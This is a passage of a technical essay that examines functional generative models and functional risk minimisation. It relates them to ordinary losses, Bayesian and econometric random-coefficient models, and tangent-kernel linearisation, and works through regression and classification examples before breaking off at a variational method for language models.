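This argument seems weaker for language models than for houses. The model's input, such as a page from a play, already distinguishes a play from an encyclopaedia, so one function can continue either in the right style. Only variation that the input leaves unexplained, such as the choice of style at the start of a passage, needs a noise model. *A Survey of Stochastic Parameter Regression* (Rosenberg, 1973) makes the same distinction for regression. If observable quantities explain why parameters vary, the function should include that variation, and random parameters should only supplement that analysis.

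Drawing parameter settings separately for each example also discards information about how examples are related. Houses on the same street share a neighbourhood, and the words of a play share an author, so their parameter settings should be similar. An FGM draws these settings independently unless it treats the whole street or play as one example.

### Ordinary losses as special cases

Squared error corresponds to an FGM in which only one parameter varies. Write the network as $f_\theta(x)=g_w(x)+\beta$, where $\beta$ is the bias added to the output and $w$ stands for all the other parameters. Let every example have the same $w$ but its own bias, with $\beta_i\sim\mathcal N(\beta,\sigma^2)$. An exact fit requires $g_w(x_i)+\beta_i=y_i$, and only one bias achieves it:

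$$\beta_i=y_i-g_w(x_i),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta_i-\beta=y_i-f_\theta(x_i).$$

The distance between the typical bias and the example's own bias is therefore the ordinary prediction error. Gaussian noise in the bias gives the data the same likelihood as Gaussian noise in the output, so the most probable parameters are again the ones that minimise the average squared error.

Alet and colleagues prove similar results for three other losses:

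| Loss | What happens to the output bias |
|---|---|
| Absolute error | It varies with Laplace noise |
| Cross-entropy | Each class score receives independent Gumbel noise, and the highest score determines the label |
| Accuracy | It stays the same with probability $p$, and otherwise receives noise so wide that every class is equally likely |

The Gumbel distribution is a skewed distribution that arises in the study of extreme values. If a classifier gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, adding Gumbel noise to the scores gives the third class the highest score in exactly 10% of draws. The loss when the third class is correct is therefore $-\ln0.1$, as it is for ordinary cross-entropy. Many different biases can produce the right class, unlike with squared error, where only one can produce the right number.

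For accuracy with $C$ classes, the proof uses $p=(e-1)/(C+e-1)$. With ten classes, $p$ is about 0.15, and a label has a probability of 0.232 if it matches the prediction and 0.085 if it doesn't. These probabilities differ by a factor of $e$, so a correct prediction raises the log-likelihood by exactly 1 compared with an incorrect one. Any other $p$ strictly between 0 and 1 would give the same best parameters, because each correct prediction would still raise the log-likelihood by a fixed amount.

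These results show that an FGM changes how a network learns when parameters other than the output bias also vary, as the price per square metre does in the housing example. If only the output bias varies, the FGM gives the familiar losses.

### What the universal distribution theorem guarantees

A linear FGM can represent only some kinds of noise, but Alet and colleagues prove that FGMs built from sufficiently large networks can come arbitrarily close to a wide class of distributions. Their universal distribution theorem applies to inputs and outputs whose coordinates all lie between 0 and 1, and to networks with at least four layers and sigmoidal (S-shaped) activation functions. Let $q$ be the true distribution of examples. For every set of possible outputs, its probability given $x$ must change continuously as $x$ changes, and also as one multiplies all the outputs by a factor close to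 1. Then for any $\varepsilon>0$ there are a hidden-layer width and an FGM distribution $p$ with

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(p,q)<\varepsilon.$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $p$ and $q$ give to any event.

The continuity conditions exclude even the noiseless relation $y=x$, because the probability that $y$ is exactly 0.5 jumps from 0 to 1 when $x$ reaches 0.5. They also exclude class labels coded as 0 and 1, because multiplying a label of 1 by 1.01 gives a value that is neither 0 nor 1.

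The proof constructs a network that works as a lookup table. The first three hidden layers have fixed weights that divide the input space into small cells and identify the cell containing $x$. Each cell has its own output weight, drawn from the true distribution of labels at one corner of that cell. As the cells shrink, continuity makes the label distribution at the corner a good approximation for the rest of the cell. The activation functions are smooth, so the boundaries between cells are slightly blurred, and the second continuity condition limits the error this causes.

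This result shows what an FGM can represent, but it provides no way to learn the distribution from a finite data set. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. Dividing each pixel's range into two intervals gives $2^{784}$ cells, or about $10^{236}$, so nearly every new image would fall in a cell with no training examples. The construction doesn't support the argument about edges either, because all its randomness is in the output weights and it would represent scattered pixel noise as readily as a shifted line.

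### Variation between examples and uncertainty about one truth

Bayesian learning also uses a distribution over parameters, but it usually assumes a single true setting $\theta^*$ with noise in the outputs. It starts from a prior that expresses what is known about $\theta^*$ and updates it using the data. In an FGM, the distribution instead describes real differences between examples, which remain however much data there is.

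Suppose that every house in the training set has size 1, so its price is $\lambda$ plus any noise. A Bayesian model has one unknown $\lambda$, with a prior variance of 1 and output noise of variance 1. After 99 sales, the variance of $\lambda$ is $1/(1+99)=0.01$. In an FGM where $\lambda_i\sim\mathcal N(\mu,1)$, the same sales give a precise estimate of the average $\mu$, but the next house's $\lambda_i$ still has a variance of 1. With plenty of data, the two models predict nearly the same distribution of prices for houses of size 1. Their predictions differ for houses of size 2, because the Bayesian model's output noise still has a variance of 1 while the FGM's price variance is 4.

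The two kinds of distribution are compatible. One could put a prior on $\mu$ and update it in the usual way, which gives a hierarchical Bayesian model. Alet and colleagues describe an FGM as a special case of hierarchical Bayes in which each group contains one example and the group's parameters determine the label exactly. FRM then looks for one good $\theta^*$, which avoids averaging predictions over many parameter settings as a full Bayesian method would. (Some Bayesian methods put their priors directly on functions, which is a separate idea.)

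### Random coefficients in econometrics

For linear functions this noise model is more than fifty years old. Hildreth and Houck published a regression model in 1968 that Griffiths (1971), in *Estimation of Actual Response Coefficients in the Hildreth-Houck Random Coefficient Model*, writes as

$$y_t=\sum_{k=1}^{K}z_{tk}b_{tk},\qquad b_{tk}=\beta_k+v_{tk}.$$

The $z_{tk}$ are the inputs for observation $t$, and each coefficient $b_{tk}$ is an average $\beta_k$ plus a random deviation. The model has no separate error term, so the coefficients fit each observation exactly. Rosenberg credits Rubin with writing down the likelihood for one observation per coefficient vector in 1950.

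Griffiths also showed how to estimate each observation's own coefficients, by dividing its error between them in proportion to how much each contributes to the variance. Suppose the average line is $2x$ and the slope and intercept both have a variance of 1. The example $(3,7)$ has an error of 1. The slope contributes $3^2\times1=9$ to the variance and the intercept contributes 1, so the slope accounts for 0.9 of the error and the intercept for 0.1. The slope therefore increases by $0.9/3=0.3$ and the intercept by 0.1, so the example's own line is $2.3x+0.1$, which passes through $(3,7)$. Griffiths proved that no other linear unbiased estimator is more precise when the variances are known.

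Economists had also noticed that ordinary regression is a random-coefficient model in which only the intercept varies. Langham and Mara (1973), in *More Realistic Single Equation Models Through Specification of Random Coefficients*, saw little reason to assume this in most applications. If farms differ in how much they gain from an input, a farmer who uses more of it changes both the average harvest and its variance. Rosenberg called the distinction between disturbances and random parameters "purely arbitrary", since an additive error can always be relabelled as a varying intercept. The proof for squared error in the previous sections of the FGM argument uses this relabelling.

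*Efficient Inference in a Random Coefficient Regression Model* (Swamy, 1970) lets coefficients vary across units but holds them constant over time. It applies this model to the annual investment of eleven firms from 1935 to 1954, so each firm has twenty observations. These provide far more information about a firm's coefficients than the single observation an FGM has for each parameter setting.

Nonlinear versions also predate FGMs. Rosenberg mentions a 1972 application to drug dosage with nonlinear regressions, and the mixed logit model, which describes choices using coefficients that vary from person to person, dates from 1980. FGMs are new in letting all the parameters of a neural network vary, even when they far outnumber the examples, and in using the task's loss to determine which variations count as small. The second element leads to a new training objective. Alet and colleagues relate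 their model to hierarchical Bayes and multi-task learning, but the econometric work is the closer precedent for the linear case.

If the coefficients vary independently of the inputs, ordinary least squares still estimates the average coefficients without bias, but it may be less precise than a method that uses the changing variance. Rosenberg reports substantial gains in simulations where parameters drifted over time. However, Langham and Mara report simulations by Froehlich in which ordinary least squares was on average very satisfactory for estimating the average coefficients, even with 25 observations. A more realistic noise model can therefore be correct and still make little difference to the predictions.

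Recovering the whole distribution of coefficients is harder than estimating their average. *Semiparametric Random Coefficient Regression Models* (Beran, 1993) studied the same model as the linear FGM, though not under that name, with $y_i=A_i+x_iB_i$ and no separate error term. The data can identify the distribution of $(A,B)$ if, for example, the coefficients stay within fixed bounds and the inputs cover a continuous range. Without restrictions on the coefficients, identification often requires inputs that cover the whole space, according to *Nonparametric classes for identification in random coefficients models* (2021).

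Even an identifiable distribution can be slow to learn. Escanciano (2020), in *Irregular Identification of Structural Models with Nonparametric Unobserved Heterogeneity*, proved this for quantities such as the share of people whose coefficient is below some value. In many models, including linear ones, no regular estimator of that share attains the usual rate, at which a hundred times as much data makes the error ten times smaller. Assuming a particular family of distributions restores that rate, but the assumption may be wrong. FRM avoids part of this difficulty because it needs only a summary of $P(\theta)$ to choose $\theta^*$, just as minimising squared error needs only the mean of $y$ given $x$.

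### When an example's function depends on its input

An FGM draws $\theta_i$ from the same distribution whatever the input is. That assumption fails for house prices if large houses cluster in expensive neighbourhoods. Suppose that a cheap neighbourhood charges 2 per unit of size and an expensive one charges 3, and that there are no fees. Three quarters of the houses of size 1 are in the cheap neighbourhood, and three quarters of the houses of size 2 are in the expensive one. The average prices are

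$$0.75\times2+0.25\times3=2.25\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.25\times4+0.75\times6=5.5.$$

With equal numbers of houses of each size, the average price per unit of size is 2.5. If neighbourhood and size were independent, houses of size 2 would therefore sell for 5 on average instead of 5.5.

A linear FGM can still reproduce these prices exactly, using functions that correspond to no neighbourhood. Suppose a quarter of the draws are the line $2x$, a quarter are $3x$ and half are $4x-2$. At size 1 the price is then 2 with probability 3/4 and 3 with probability 1/4. At size 2 it is 6 with probability 3/4 and 4 with probability 1/4, which matches the data. Drawing $4x-2$ three quarters of the time and $x+2$ the rest gives the same prices with the same probabilities. Alet and colleagues describe $P(\theta)$ as determined by the data distribution and the function class, but here two different choices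 of $P(\theta)$ produce identical data.

A third size can reveal the problem. If half the houses of size 1.5 are in each neighbourhood, their average price is $1.5\times2.5=3.75$. But any distribution over straight lines that is independent of size and matches the other two averages must predict 3.875, the value on the line through them. Beran's method includes a goodness-of-fit test that can detect such failures by checking whether the fitted model's distribution of inputs and outputs is too far from the observed one. A flexible network could match all three averages and remove the mismatch, but its parameter settings would no longer correspond to real neighbourhoods.

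This may do no harm when predicting the prices of similar houses. In the two-size example, the average line $3.25x-1$ gives the correct average price at both sizes. But it would mislead an owner who wants to know what an extension is worth, because one extra unit of size adds 2 or 3 to the price, never 3.25. *Semiparametric Estimation of Correlated Random Coefficient Models without Instrumental Variables* (2019) discusses the same problem with schooling and wages. If the benefit of schooling depends on ability, and more able people stay in school longer, ordinary least squares does not recover the average benefit even with unlimited data.

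Economists often deal with this by observing the same unit more than once. If the house that sold for €330,000 at 100 square metres is later extended to 120 and sells for €396,000, and its $\lambda$ and $\beta$ have not changed, then $\lambda$ must be $66{,}000/20=$ €3,300. This works even if large houses are usually in expensive areas. *Correlated Random Coefficient Distributions in Linear Panel Models* (Botosaru and Powell, 2026) extends this approach, which builds on Chamberlain's 1982 work, to recover the full distribution of such coefficients. The method allows the coefficients to depend on the inputs in any way, but requires the remaining random terms to be independent of both the coefficients and the inputs. Botosaru and Powell applied it to households in rural Nicaragua and found that the response of calorie consumption to spending varied widely, and was near zero for many households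 and negative for some. The same calculation isn't possible with an ordinary training set, because it has one label for each input and does not record which examples share a function.

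## From the noise model to a trainable loss

Functional risk minimisation (FRM) chooses the network's single parameter setting, $\theta^*$, with a loss that Alet and colleagues derive from the expected risk. FRM therefore starts from the same aim as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and their derivations differ in only one step.

### The expected risk, rewritten

Under a functional generative model (FGM), a label is $f_\theta(x)$ for some $\theta$ drawn from $P(\theta)$ independently of $x$. Substituting this into the risk gives

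$$R(\theta^*)=\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[L(y,f_{\theta^*}(x))\right]=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P}\left[\delta(\theta,\theta^*)\right],\qquad \delta(\theta,\theta^*)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[L(f_\theta(x),f_{\theta^*}(x))\right].$$

The quantity $\delta$ is the average loss between two functions over the distribution of inputs. If we could observe the parameter settings that generated the data, finding the best $\theta^*$ would often be easy. For straight lines and squared error, it would be the average of those settings.

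Alet and colleagues then turn closeness to $f_{\theta^*}$ into a probability distribution over parameters:

$$Q_{\theta^*}(\theta)=\frac{e^{-\delta(\theta,\theta^*)}}{Z(\theta^*)},\qquad Z(\theta^*)=\int e^{-\delta(\theta,\theta^*)}\,d\theta.$$

The normaliser $Z$ makes the probabilities integrate to 1. Since $\delta=-\ln Q_{\theta^*}-\ln Z$, the risk becomes

$$R(\theta^*)=\underbrace{-\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P}\left[\ln Q_{\theta^*}(\theta)\right]}_{\text{cross-entropy}}-\ln Z(\theta^*).$$

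They read the cross-entropy as a term that matches $Q_{\theta^*}$ to $P$, and $-\ln Z$ as a regulariser that penalises a sharply peaked $Q_{\theta^*}$. But the cross-entropy contains a $\ln Z$ of its own:

$$R(\theta^*)=\left(\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P}\left[\delta(\theta,\theta^*)\right]+\ln Z(\theta^*)\right)-\ln Z(\theta^*).$$

The two $\ln Z$ terms cancel for every $\theta^*$. The equation is still the expected risk, and the derivation has so far added no regularisation.

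### The step that changes the objective

The cross-entropy needs samples from $P(\theta)$, and a data set contains only pairs $(x_i,y_i)$. Alet and colleagues therefore score the pairs. They ask how probable each label would be if the parameter settings came from $Q_{\theta^*}$, and choose the $\theta^*$ that maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ln\int_{\theta_i:\,f_{\theta_i}(x_i)=y_i}e^{-\delta(\theta_i,\theta^*)}\,d\theta_i-\ln Z(\theta^*)\right].$$

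This is maximum likelihood for an FGM, with $Q_{\theta^*}$ in place of the unknown $P$. The likelihood of observed pairs has replaced a cross-entropy over parameters. The term that cancelled the normaliser is also gone, so $\ln Z$ now affects training whenever it varies with $\theta^*$.

For a constant model $f_c(x)=c$ with squared error, $Z$ equals $\sqrt\pi$ for every $c^*$, so the objective reduces to ERM. It also reduces to ERM whenever only the output bias varies.

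For richer models, the change has a drawback. Maximum likelihood finds the $Q_{\theta^*}$ that best describes the data, but its centre may not be the function with the lowest risk. For straight lines with squared error and unlimited data, the two agree if the true average of $y$ is a straight line in $x$. If it isn't, ERM still converges to the line with the lowest expected squared error, while FRM may converge to a different one. The derivation therefore motivates FRM as a different estimator, which can outperform ERM by being more precise when data are limited, but it doesn't show that FRM is a better way to minimise the risk.

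### An integral over every function that fits

The integral for one example runs over every parameter setting that fits that example exactly. For the house that sold for €330,000, this set was a line in the plane of possible $(\lambda,\beta)$. For a network with a million parameters, it is a curved surface of 999,999 dimensions, and each training example has a different one. Random sampling doesn't help with numerical labels, because a randomly drawn network has no chance of predicting $y_i$ exactly. Evaluating the integrand at even one point requires averaging a loss over the input distribution, and all the integrals change whenever $\theta^*$ does.

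A more basic problem is that the normaliser is infinite for many networks. For example, if a hidden unit computes $v\max(0,wx)$, multiplying $w$ by any positive number and dividing $v$ by the same number leaves the function unchanged. The region of parameter settings that give nearly the same function is therefore unbounded and has infinite volume, and $e^{-\delta}$ stays well above zero throughout it. Strictly, $Q_{\theta^*}$ is a probability distribution for such a network only if something else limits the parameters, such as a bounded range or a prior.

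### The small-perturbation approximation

Alet and colleagues avoid the exact integral by assuming that a very small change to $\theta^*$ is enough to fit any one example. A network of 10,000 parameters may be too small to fit a whole data set, but fitting one example means satisfying only one equation. Suppose the network's output at $x_i$ has a derivative of 1 with respect to each parameter. Moving every parameter by just 0.0001 would then raise the output by 1.

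Write $\theta_i=\theta^*+\Delta$. The approximation has two parts. A first-order Taylor expansion makes the output linear in the perturbation,

$$f_{\theta^*+\Delta}(x_i)\approx f_{\theta^*}(x_i)+J_i^\top\Delta,$$

where the Jacobian $J_i$ holds the derivatives of the output at $x_i$ with respect to the parameters. A second-order expansion of $\delta$ then makes $Q_{\theta^*}$ a Gaussian with mean $\theta^*$ and covariance $H^{-1}$, where the curvature matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives of $\delta$. There is no first-order term, since $\delta$ is at its minimum when $\Delta=0$. The curved surface becomes flat and the integral has a closed form.

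Alet and colleagues compare their assumption to work on the neural tangent kernel. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied

$$\Theta(x,x')=J(x)^\top J(x'),$$

which measures how far a small gradient step on an example at $x'$ moves the output at $x$. They proved that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, this kernel stops changing during training. The network then behaves like a linear model in its parameters, with the Jacobians as its features. At any finite width the kernel does change.

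How well the linear approximation works depends on more than size. If $r$ is the error to correct, the shortest linear correction has length $|r|/\|J\|$, and the neglected second-order term is at most about

$$\frac{|r|}{2}\cdot\frac{\|D^2f\|}{\|J\|^2}$$

as a fraction of $r$, where $D^2f$ holds the second derivatives of the output. For $f=\theta^2$ at $\theta=1$, raising the output by 0.5 should take a step of 0.25, which in fact gives 1.5625 instead of 1.5, an overshoot of 12.5%. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, derived essentially this ratio, without the factor of one half, as a criterion for when a whole training run stays close to its linear approximation. They call such a run lazy. Almost any model can be made lazy by multiplying its output by a large constant, provided that its initial output is close to zero, so laziness is a matter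 of scale and doesn't require a huge network.

Evidence suggests that ordinary networks are often not lazy. Chizat and colleagues found that standard convolutional networks for images performed worse when forced into the lazy regime. Minoza, Medina and Ibañez (2026), in *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width*, studied a simplified form of attention, the operation transformers use to combine information from different positions. They estimate that matching the tangent-kernel limit on MNIST would require a width above $10^{24}$, and in their experiments the distance from the limit did not shrink steadily as the network grew.

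These findings weaken the analogy more than the method. FRM can recompute $J_i$ and $H$ at the current $\theta^*$, so the linear approximation has to hold only over the change that fits one example, not over a whole training run. Fine-tuning might be a closer comparison, because it changes a trained network relatively little. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, and measured how far its predictions were from those of a linearised copy. On a two-class sentiment task, the KL divergence was 0.54 with no penalty on moving away from the original parameters and 0.32 with the strongest penalty, which lowered accuracy from 91.6% to 89.3%. Even modest fine-tuning can leave the linear regime, although fitting thousands of examples is a bigger change than fitting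 one.

The integral poses a harder difficulty. Alet and colleagues concede in a footnote that a small sufficient perturbation shows that a lot of probability lies near $\theta^*$, but not that the approximation is accurate for the entire integral. If $H$ is invertible and there are $p$ parameters, a draw from the Gaussian $Q_{\theta^*}$ has an expected $\delta$ of $p/2$. That is 0.5 for the constant model and 500,000 for a model with a million parameters. In the larger model, a typical draw is a function whose average squared distance from $f_{\theta^*}$ is half a million. If the labels are numbers around 1, almost all of $Q_{\theta^*}$ lies far outside the region where anyone would trust a linear approximation. Multiplying the loss by a large constant before taking the exponential would narrow $Q_{\theta^*}$, but would require choosing the constant.

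### The regression loss

With a Gaussian $\Delta$ and a linear output, the label at $x_i$ is also Gaussian. Its mean is $f_{\theta^*}(x_i)$ and its variance is

$$s_i=J_i^\top H^{-1}J_i.$$

Taking the logarithm of its density and dropping constants leaves the FRM loss for a single numerical output:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\frac{\left(y_i-f_{\theta^*}(x_i)\right)^2}{s_i}+\ln s_i\right].$$

For squared error, $H$ is twice the average of $J(x)J(x)^\top$ over inputs. Alet and colleagues leave out the 2 in their formula for linear models, which doesn't affect the fitted line. We also leave it out below for simplicity.

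The first term measures how much the function must change to correct its errors. Among all perturbations that correct an error $r_i$ at $x_i$, the smallest average squared change to the function is exactly $r_i^2/s_i$. The loss is therefore small if slight changes to the function would fit each example, and large if fitting the examples would disturb its outputs elsewhere. In this sense FRM compares functions, even though the formula contains an ordinary residual.

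The term $\ln s_i$ comes from the normaliser of the Gaussian density. Without it, training could reduce the loss without improving predictions, by moving to parameters that make $s_i$ large wherever the errors are large. The average of $s_i$ over the inputs that define $H$ always equals the rank of $H$, which is $p$ if $H$ is invertible, and this also limits how far $s_i$ can rise everywhere at once. In a neural network both $J_i$ and $H$ depend on $\theta^*$, so, as Alet and colleagues note, the loss is more than a weighted squared error.

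If we average $H$ over only the $n$ training inputs, and an over-parameterised network can change its output at any one of them without changing the others, the FRM loss is ordinary squared error apart from constants. The smallest mean squared change in the outputs that corrects an error $r_i$ is then $r_i^2/n$, because only one of the $n$ outputs has to change. Hence $s_i=n$ for every example (with a pseudo-inverse if $H$ has no ordinary inverse). FRM differs from ERM for such a network only if we average $H$ over many more inputs or add something to it, such as a small multiple of the identity matrix. If we add something, the examples' weights in the loss depend on that addition as well as on the network.

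### Changing the units changes the loss

Multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't change which parameters minimise the expected risk, but it does change FRM, because $e^{-\delta}$ depends on the size of $\delta$. Suppose we record prices in cents instead of euros, and multiply the network's outputs by 100 to match. Every squared residual grows by a factor of 10,000, and so does the first term of the loss. The Jacobians grow by a factor of 100 and $H$ by a factor of 10,000, so $s_i=J_i^\top H^{-1}J_i$ and the $\ln s_i$ term stay the same.

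This can change which of two parameter settings is better. Suppose a one-parameter network has an error of 1 on each of two examples, at both setting A and setting B. The values of $s_i$ are 1 and 1 at A, and 1.8 and 0.2 at B.

| | Squared-error term | Log term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, original units | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| B, original units | 5.56 | −1.02 | 4.53 |
| A, all values divided by 10 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
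| B, all values divided by 10 | 0.06 | −1.02 | −0.97 |

FRM gives A the lower loss in the original units and B the lower loss in the larger ones, although only the units have changed. In a large network with labels around 1, the average $s_i$ can be in the thousands or millions, so the squared-error term may be tiny compared with changes in $\ln s_i$. A natural fix is to replace $s_i$ with $\sigma^2s_i$ and estimate $\sigma^2$ from the data, as statisticians do for other noise models. The problem doesn't arise for linear models, because $s_i$ doesn't depend on the parameters and the log term is constant.

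### Five points and two lines

In the linear case, $f(x)=\lambda x+\beta$ has the Jacobian $(x,1)$, whatever the parameters are. The approximations become exact, and FRM minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(y_i-\lambda x_i-\beta)^2}{s_i},\qquad s_i=1+\frac{(x_i-\bar x)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(x)},$$

where $\bar x$ is the mean input. This is weighted least squares, a standard method that multiplies each squared residual by a weight before adding them up. Here the weight is $1/s_i$.

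Take the inputs −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, with labels −2, −1, 0, 1 and 4. The mean input is 0 and the variance is 2, so $s_i=1+x_i^2/2$:

| $x$ | $y$ | $s$ | FRM weight | ERM prediction | FRM prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | 3 | 1/3 | −2.40 | −2.44 |
| −1 | −1 | 1.5 | 2/3 | −1.00 | −1.11 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2/3 | 1.80 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1/3 | 3.20 | 2.89 |

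ERM gives $y=1.4x+0.4$. For FRM, the weights add up to 3, the weighted sum of $x^2$ is 4 and the weighted sum of $xy$ is $16/3$. The slope is therefore $4/3$, the intercept is $(2/3)/3$, and the line is $y=1.333x+0.222$.

The weights follow from how much the whole line must change to move at one input. The change $\tfrac13+\tfrac13x$ raises the line by 1 at $x=2$, and its average square over the five inputs is only 1/3. Raising the line by 1 at $x=0$ requires an average squared change of at least 1, achieved by lifting the whole line by 1. FRM therefore counts an error at the edge as weaker evidence against the line than an equal error in the middle.

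Whether this helps depends on the noise. The next table gives the variance of the estimated slope over repeated samples at these five inputs. It also gives the excess error, which is the squared error in the predicted average label, averaged over the same inputs. Both values are for the case where the true average label is a straight-line function of the input.

| Source of noise | Slope variance, ERM | Slope variance, FRM | Excess error, ERM | Excess error, FRM |
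|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal variance of 1 at every point | 0.100 | 0.111 | 0.400 | 0.457 |
| Slope only, variance 1 | 0.340 | 0.278 | 1.080 | 0.753 |
| Slope variance 0.5, intercept variance 1 | 0.270 | 0.250 | 0.940 | 0.833 |

FRM's slope variance is 11% higher than ERM's with equal noise at every point, and 18% lower with noise only in the slope. In the last row, which uses the noise assumed under $Q_{\theta^*}$, FRM's weights are the best possible, but its slope variance is only 7% lower. With slope noise alone, the ideal weights would differ from both FRM's and ERM's, because the point at $x=0$ would have no noise and would give the intercept exactly.

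If the true average isn't a line, the ERM line can have a lower average squared error than the FRM line. For example, if these five pairs were the entire population, the ERM line's error would be 0.32 and the FRM line's would be 0.36, and more copies of the same five pairs would never close the gap.

In this example, FRM's weights depend only on the inputs. The point $(2,4)$ has a low weight because it is far from the mean input, and its weight would still be 1/3 if its label were 2 and it lay on the line $y=x$ with the others. Other versions of weighted least squares estimate the noise at each point from the residuals, so they can detect which points are noisier. FRM can't do this, and it doesn't always protect against outliers. For example, if the points lay on $y=x$ except for a label of 2 at $x=0$, ERM's intercept would be 0.4 and FRM's would be 0.667, which is further from the line's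 intercept of 0.

This is in tension with the house-price example that Alet and colleagues use to motivate the method, in which noise increases with size. If the model is a line with an intercept, FRM gives houses of sizes 1, 2 and 3 weights of 0.4, 1 and 0.4, which implies that prices are equally noisy for the smallest and largest houses. If the model is a line through the origin, $y=\lambda x$, then $s_i$ is proportional to $x_i^2$, and FRM's weighting is exactly the one that suits noise in the price per unit of size. The distribution $Q_{\theta^*}$ depends on the loss, the inputs and the architecture, and in a linear model the actual noise in the data does not affect its shape.

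### Classification

In binary classification with labels $y_i=\pm1$, any function whose output at $x_i$ has the right sign fits the example. These functions fill a half-space on one side of the decision boundary, where regression had only a flat surface. Under the same approximation the probability of the correct sign is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{y_i\,f_{\theta^*}(x_i)}{\sqrt{s_i}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below $z$, and the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. The fraction is the distance from $\theta^*$ to the boundary, measured in the metric that $H$ defines and counted as negative for a wrong prediction.

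For an output of 1 on a positive example, the loss is 0.17 if $s_i=1$ and 0.37 if $s_i=4$. For an output of −1, the losses are 1.84 and 1.18. A larger $s_i$ therefore raises the loss on correct predictions and lowers it on mistakes. There is no separate $\ln s_i$ term because the formula uses the probability of a half-space rather than a density. In regression, the first term is lowest when the residual is zero, but here the loss keeps falling as $\theta^*$ moves deeper into the correct region.

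With $C$ classes, the correct class's score must exceed each of the other $C-1$ scores, so the integral runs over an intersection of $C-1$ half-spaces. Even in the simpler case where each class score has independent Gaussian noise, the integral has a closed form for two classes but generally none for more, as *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* explains in its 2025 comparison with the probit model. In FRM the noise is also correlated between classes, because they share parameters. The difficulty at this stage comes from the number of classes rather than the size of the network, since the parameters matter only through the $C$ scores.

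Alet and colleagues left this case open and cited *Integrals over Gaussians under Linear Domain Constraints* (Gessner, Kanjilal and Hennig, 2019), which estimates such probabilities by sampling. Direct sampling fails when the probability is tiny, because almost every sample misses the region. The paper's method starts with a much larger region, shrinks it in stages that each keep about half the samples, and multiplies the fractions kept. A probability of one in a million takes about 20 stages. The method also gives the derivatives needed for training, but training would have to repeat the procedure for every example at every update.

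More recent work makes some of these integrals much faster to compute. *Scalable Inversion of Contests with Correlated Performances, Including Softmax and Multinomial Probit* (Cotton, 2026) handles certain structured correlations, such as those produced by a few shared factors. The computation it requires grows linearly with the number of alternatives, and the paper tests the method with a million of them. A standard simulator was already two hundred times slower with 200 alternatives. Simulation remains appropriate for correlations without a simple structure, and nobody has shown that the correlations in FRM have one, so using this method might require a further approximation.

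Alet and colleagues suggest two ways to avoid the integral. One is to train $C$ binary classifiers. The other is to combine all the wrong classes into a single competing class and linearise that, which leaves one half-space. The second method is stricter than ordinary classification if the boundary is where the correct class has a probability of one half. A network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.4 and two others 0.3 each would classify the input correctly but still be on the wrong side of that boundary.

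### The cost of inverting the curvature matrix

The regression loss takes little compute for a small linear model, which requires inverting one small matrix once. For a network, $H$ has $p^2$ entries. The image network that memorised random labels has 1,649,402 parameters, so its $H$ would have 2.7 trillion entries and take up about 11 terabytes at four bytes each. The compute needed to invert a matrix directly also grows with the cube of its size.

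Alet and colleagues never store $H$. Finding $u_i=H^{-1}J_i$ means solving $Hu_i=J_i$, and an iterative solver can do that with products $Hv$ alone. For squared error,

$$Hv=\mathbb{E}_x\left[J(x)\left(J(x)^\top v\right)\right].$$

A program can calculate how moving the parameters along $v$ would change each output, then backpropagate those changes as it would ordinary errors. Each product takes about as much computation as a few passes through the network for every input in the average. Then $s_i=J_i^\top u_i$.

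They describe the product of $H^{-1}$ with a Jacobian as taking an order of magnitude more compute than a forward pass, and say that FRM can run on "mid-sized neural networks". Training could take much more compute than that ratio suggests, because every example needs its own solution. Unless the examples can share some of the work, a batch of 256 examples with 20 solver steps each requires 5,120 products per update, and each product averages over a set of inputs. A network with many outputs also needs a separate solution for each output.

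The number of solver steps depends on the condition number of $H$, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue. With the conjugate gradient method, a common solver, the number of steps grows at most in proportion to the square root of the condition number. The nonzero eigenvalues of $H$ match those of the tangent-kernel matrix for the same inputs, up to a constant factor, so measurements of that matrix give some idea of how many steps are needed. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues used 32 examples, added a small constant to every eigenvalue, and found condition numbers from about 10 to more than 11,000 as they varied the task and the layers they trained. The square roots of these condition numbers range from about 3 to over 100.

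Alet and colleagues also hope that FRM will eventually be orders of magnitude more efficient than ERM. They reason that FRM acts like a model with a separate copy of the parameters for each training example, but creates each copy only when the loss needs it. They give no running times to support this.

### A version for language models

A language model has too many parameters for the calculations above, and its vocabulary would make the multi-class integral enormous. Alet and colleagues propose a variational method for this case, which trains the model by maximising a lower bound on the likelihood. It uses a second model $q$ to generate parameter settings that probably fit an example, instead of integrating over all the settings that fit it.

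Applied directly, this would fail because every proposal would have to reproduce the example exactly and $q$ would have to output billions of numbers. Adding independent Gumbel noise to the biases of the last layer solves the first problem by replacing the exact-fit requirement with the usual softmax probability of the next token. The second can be avoided because people already adapt large models by changing very little, so only a small adaptation $a$ needs to vary between examples. The adaptation could be a prompt placed before the text, or a low-rank adapter, which adds a product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. In RoBERTa, a rank-8 adapter has 12,288 parameters, compared with 589,824 in the full matrix. For adapters on three such matrices, even the whole of $H$ would fit in about 5 gigabytes.

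The standard variational bound for this model is

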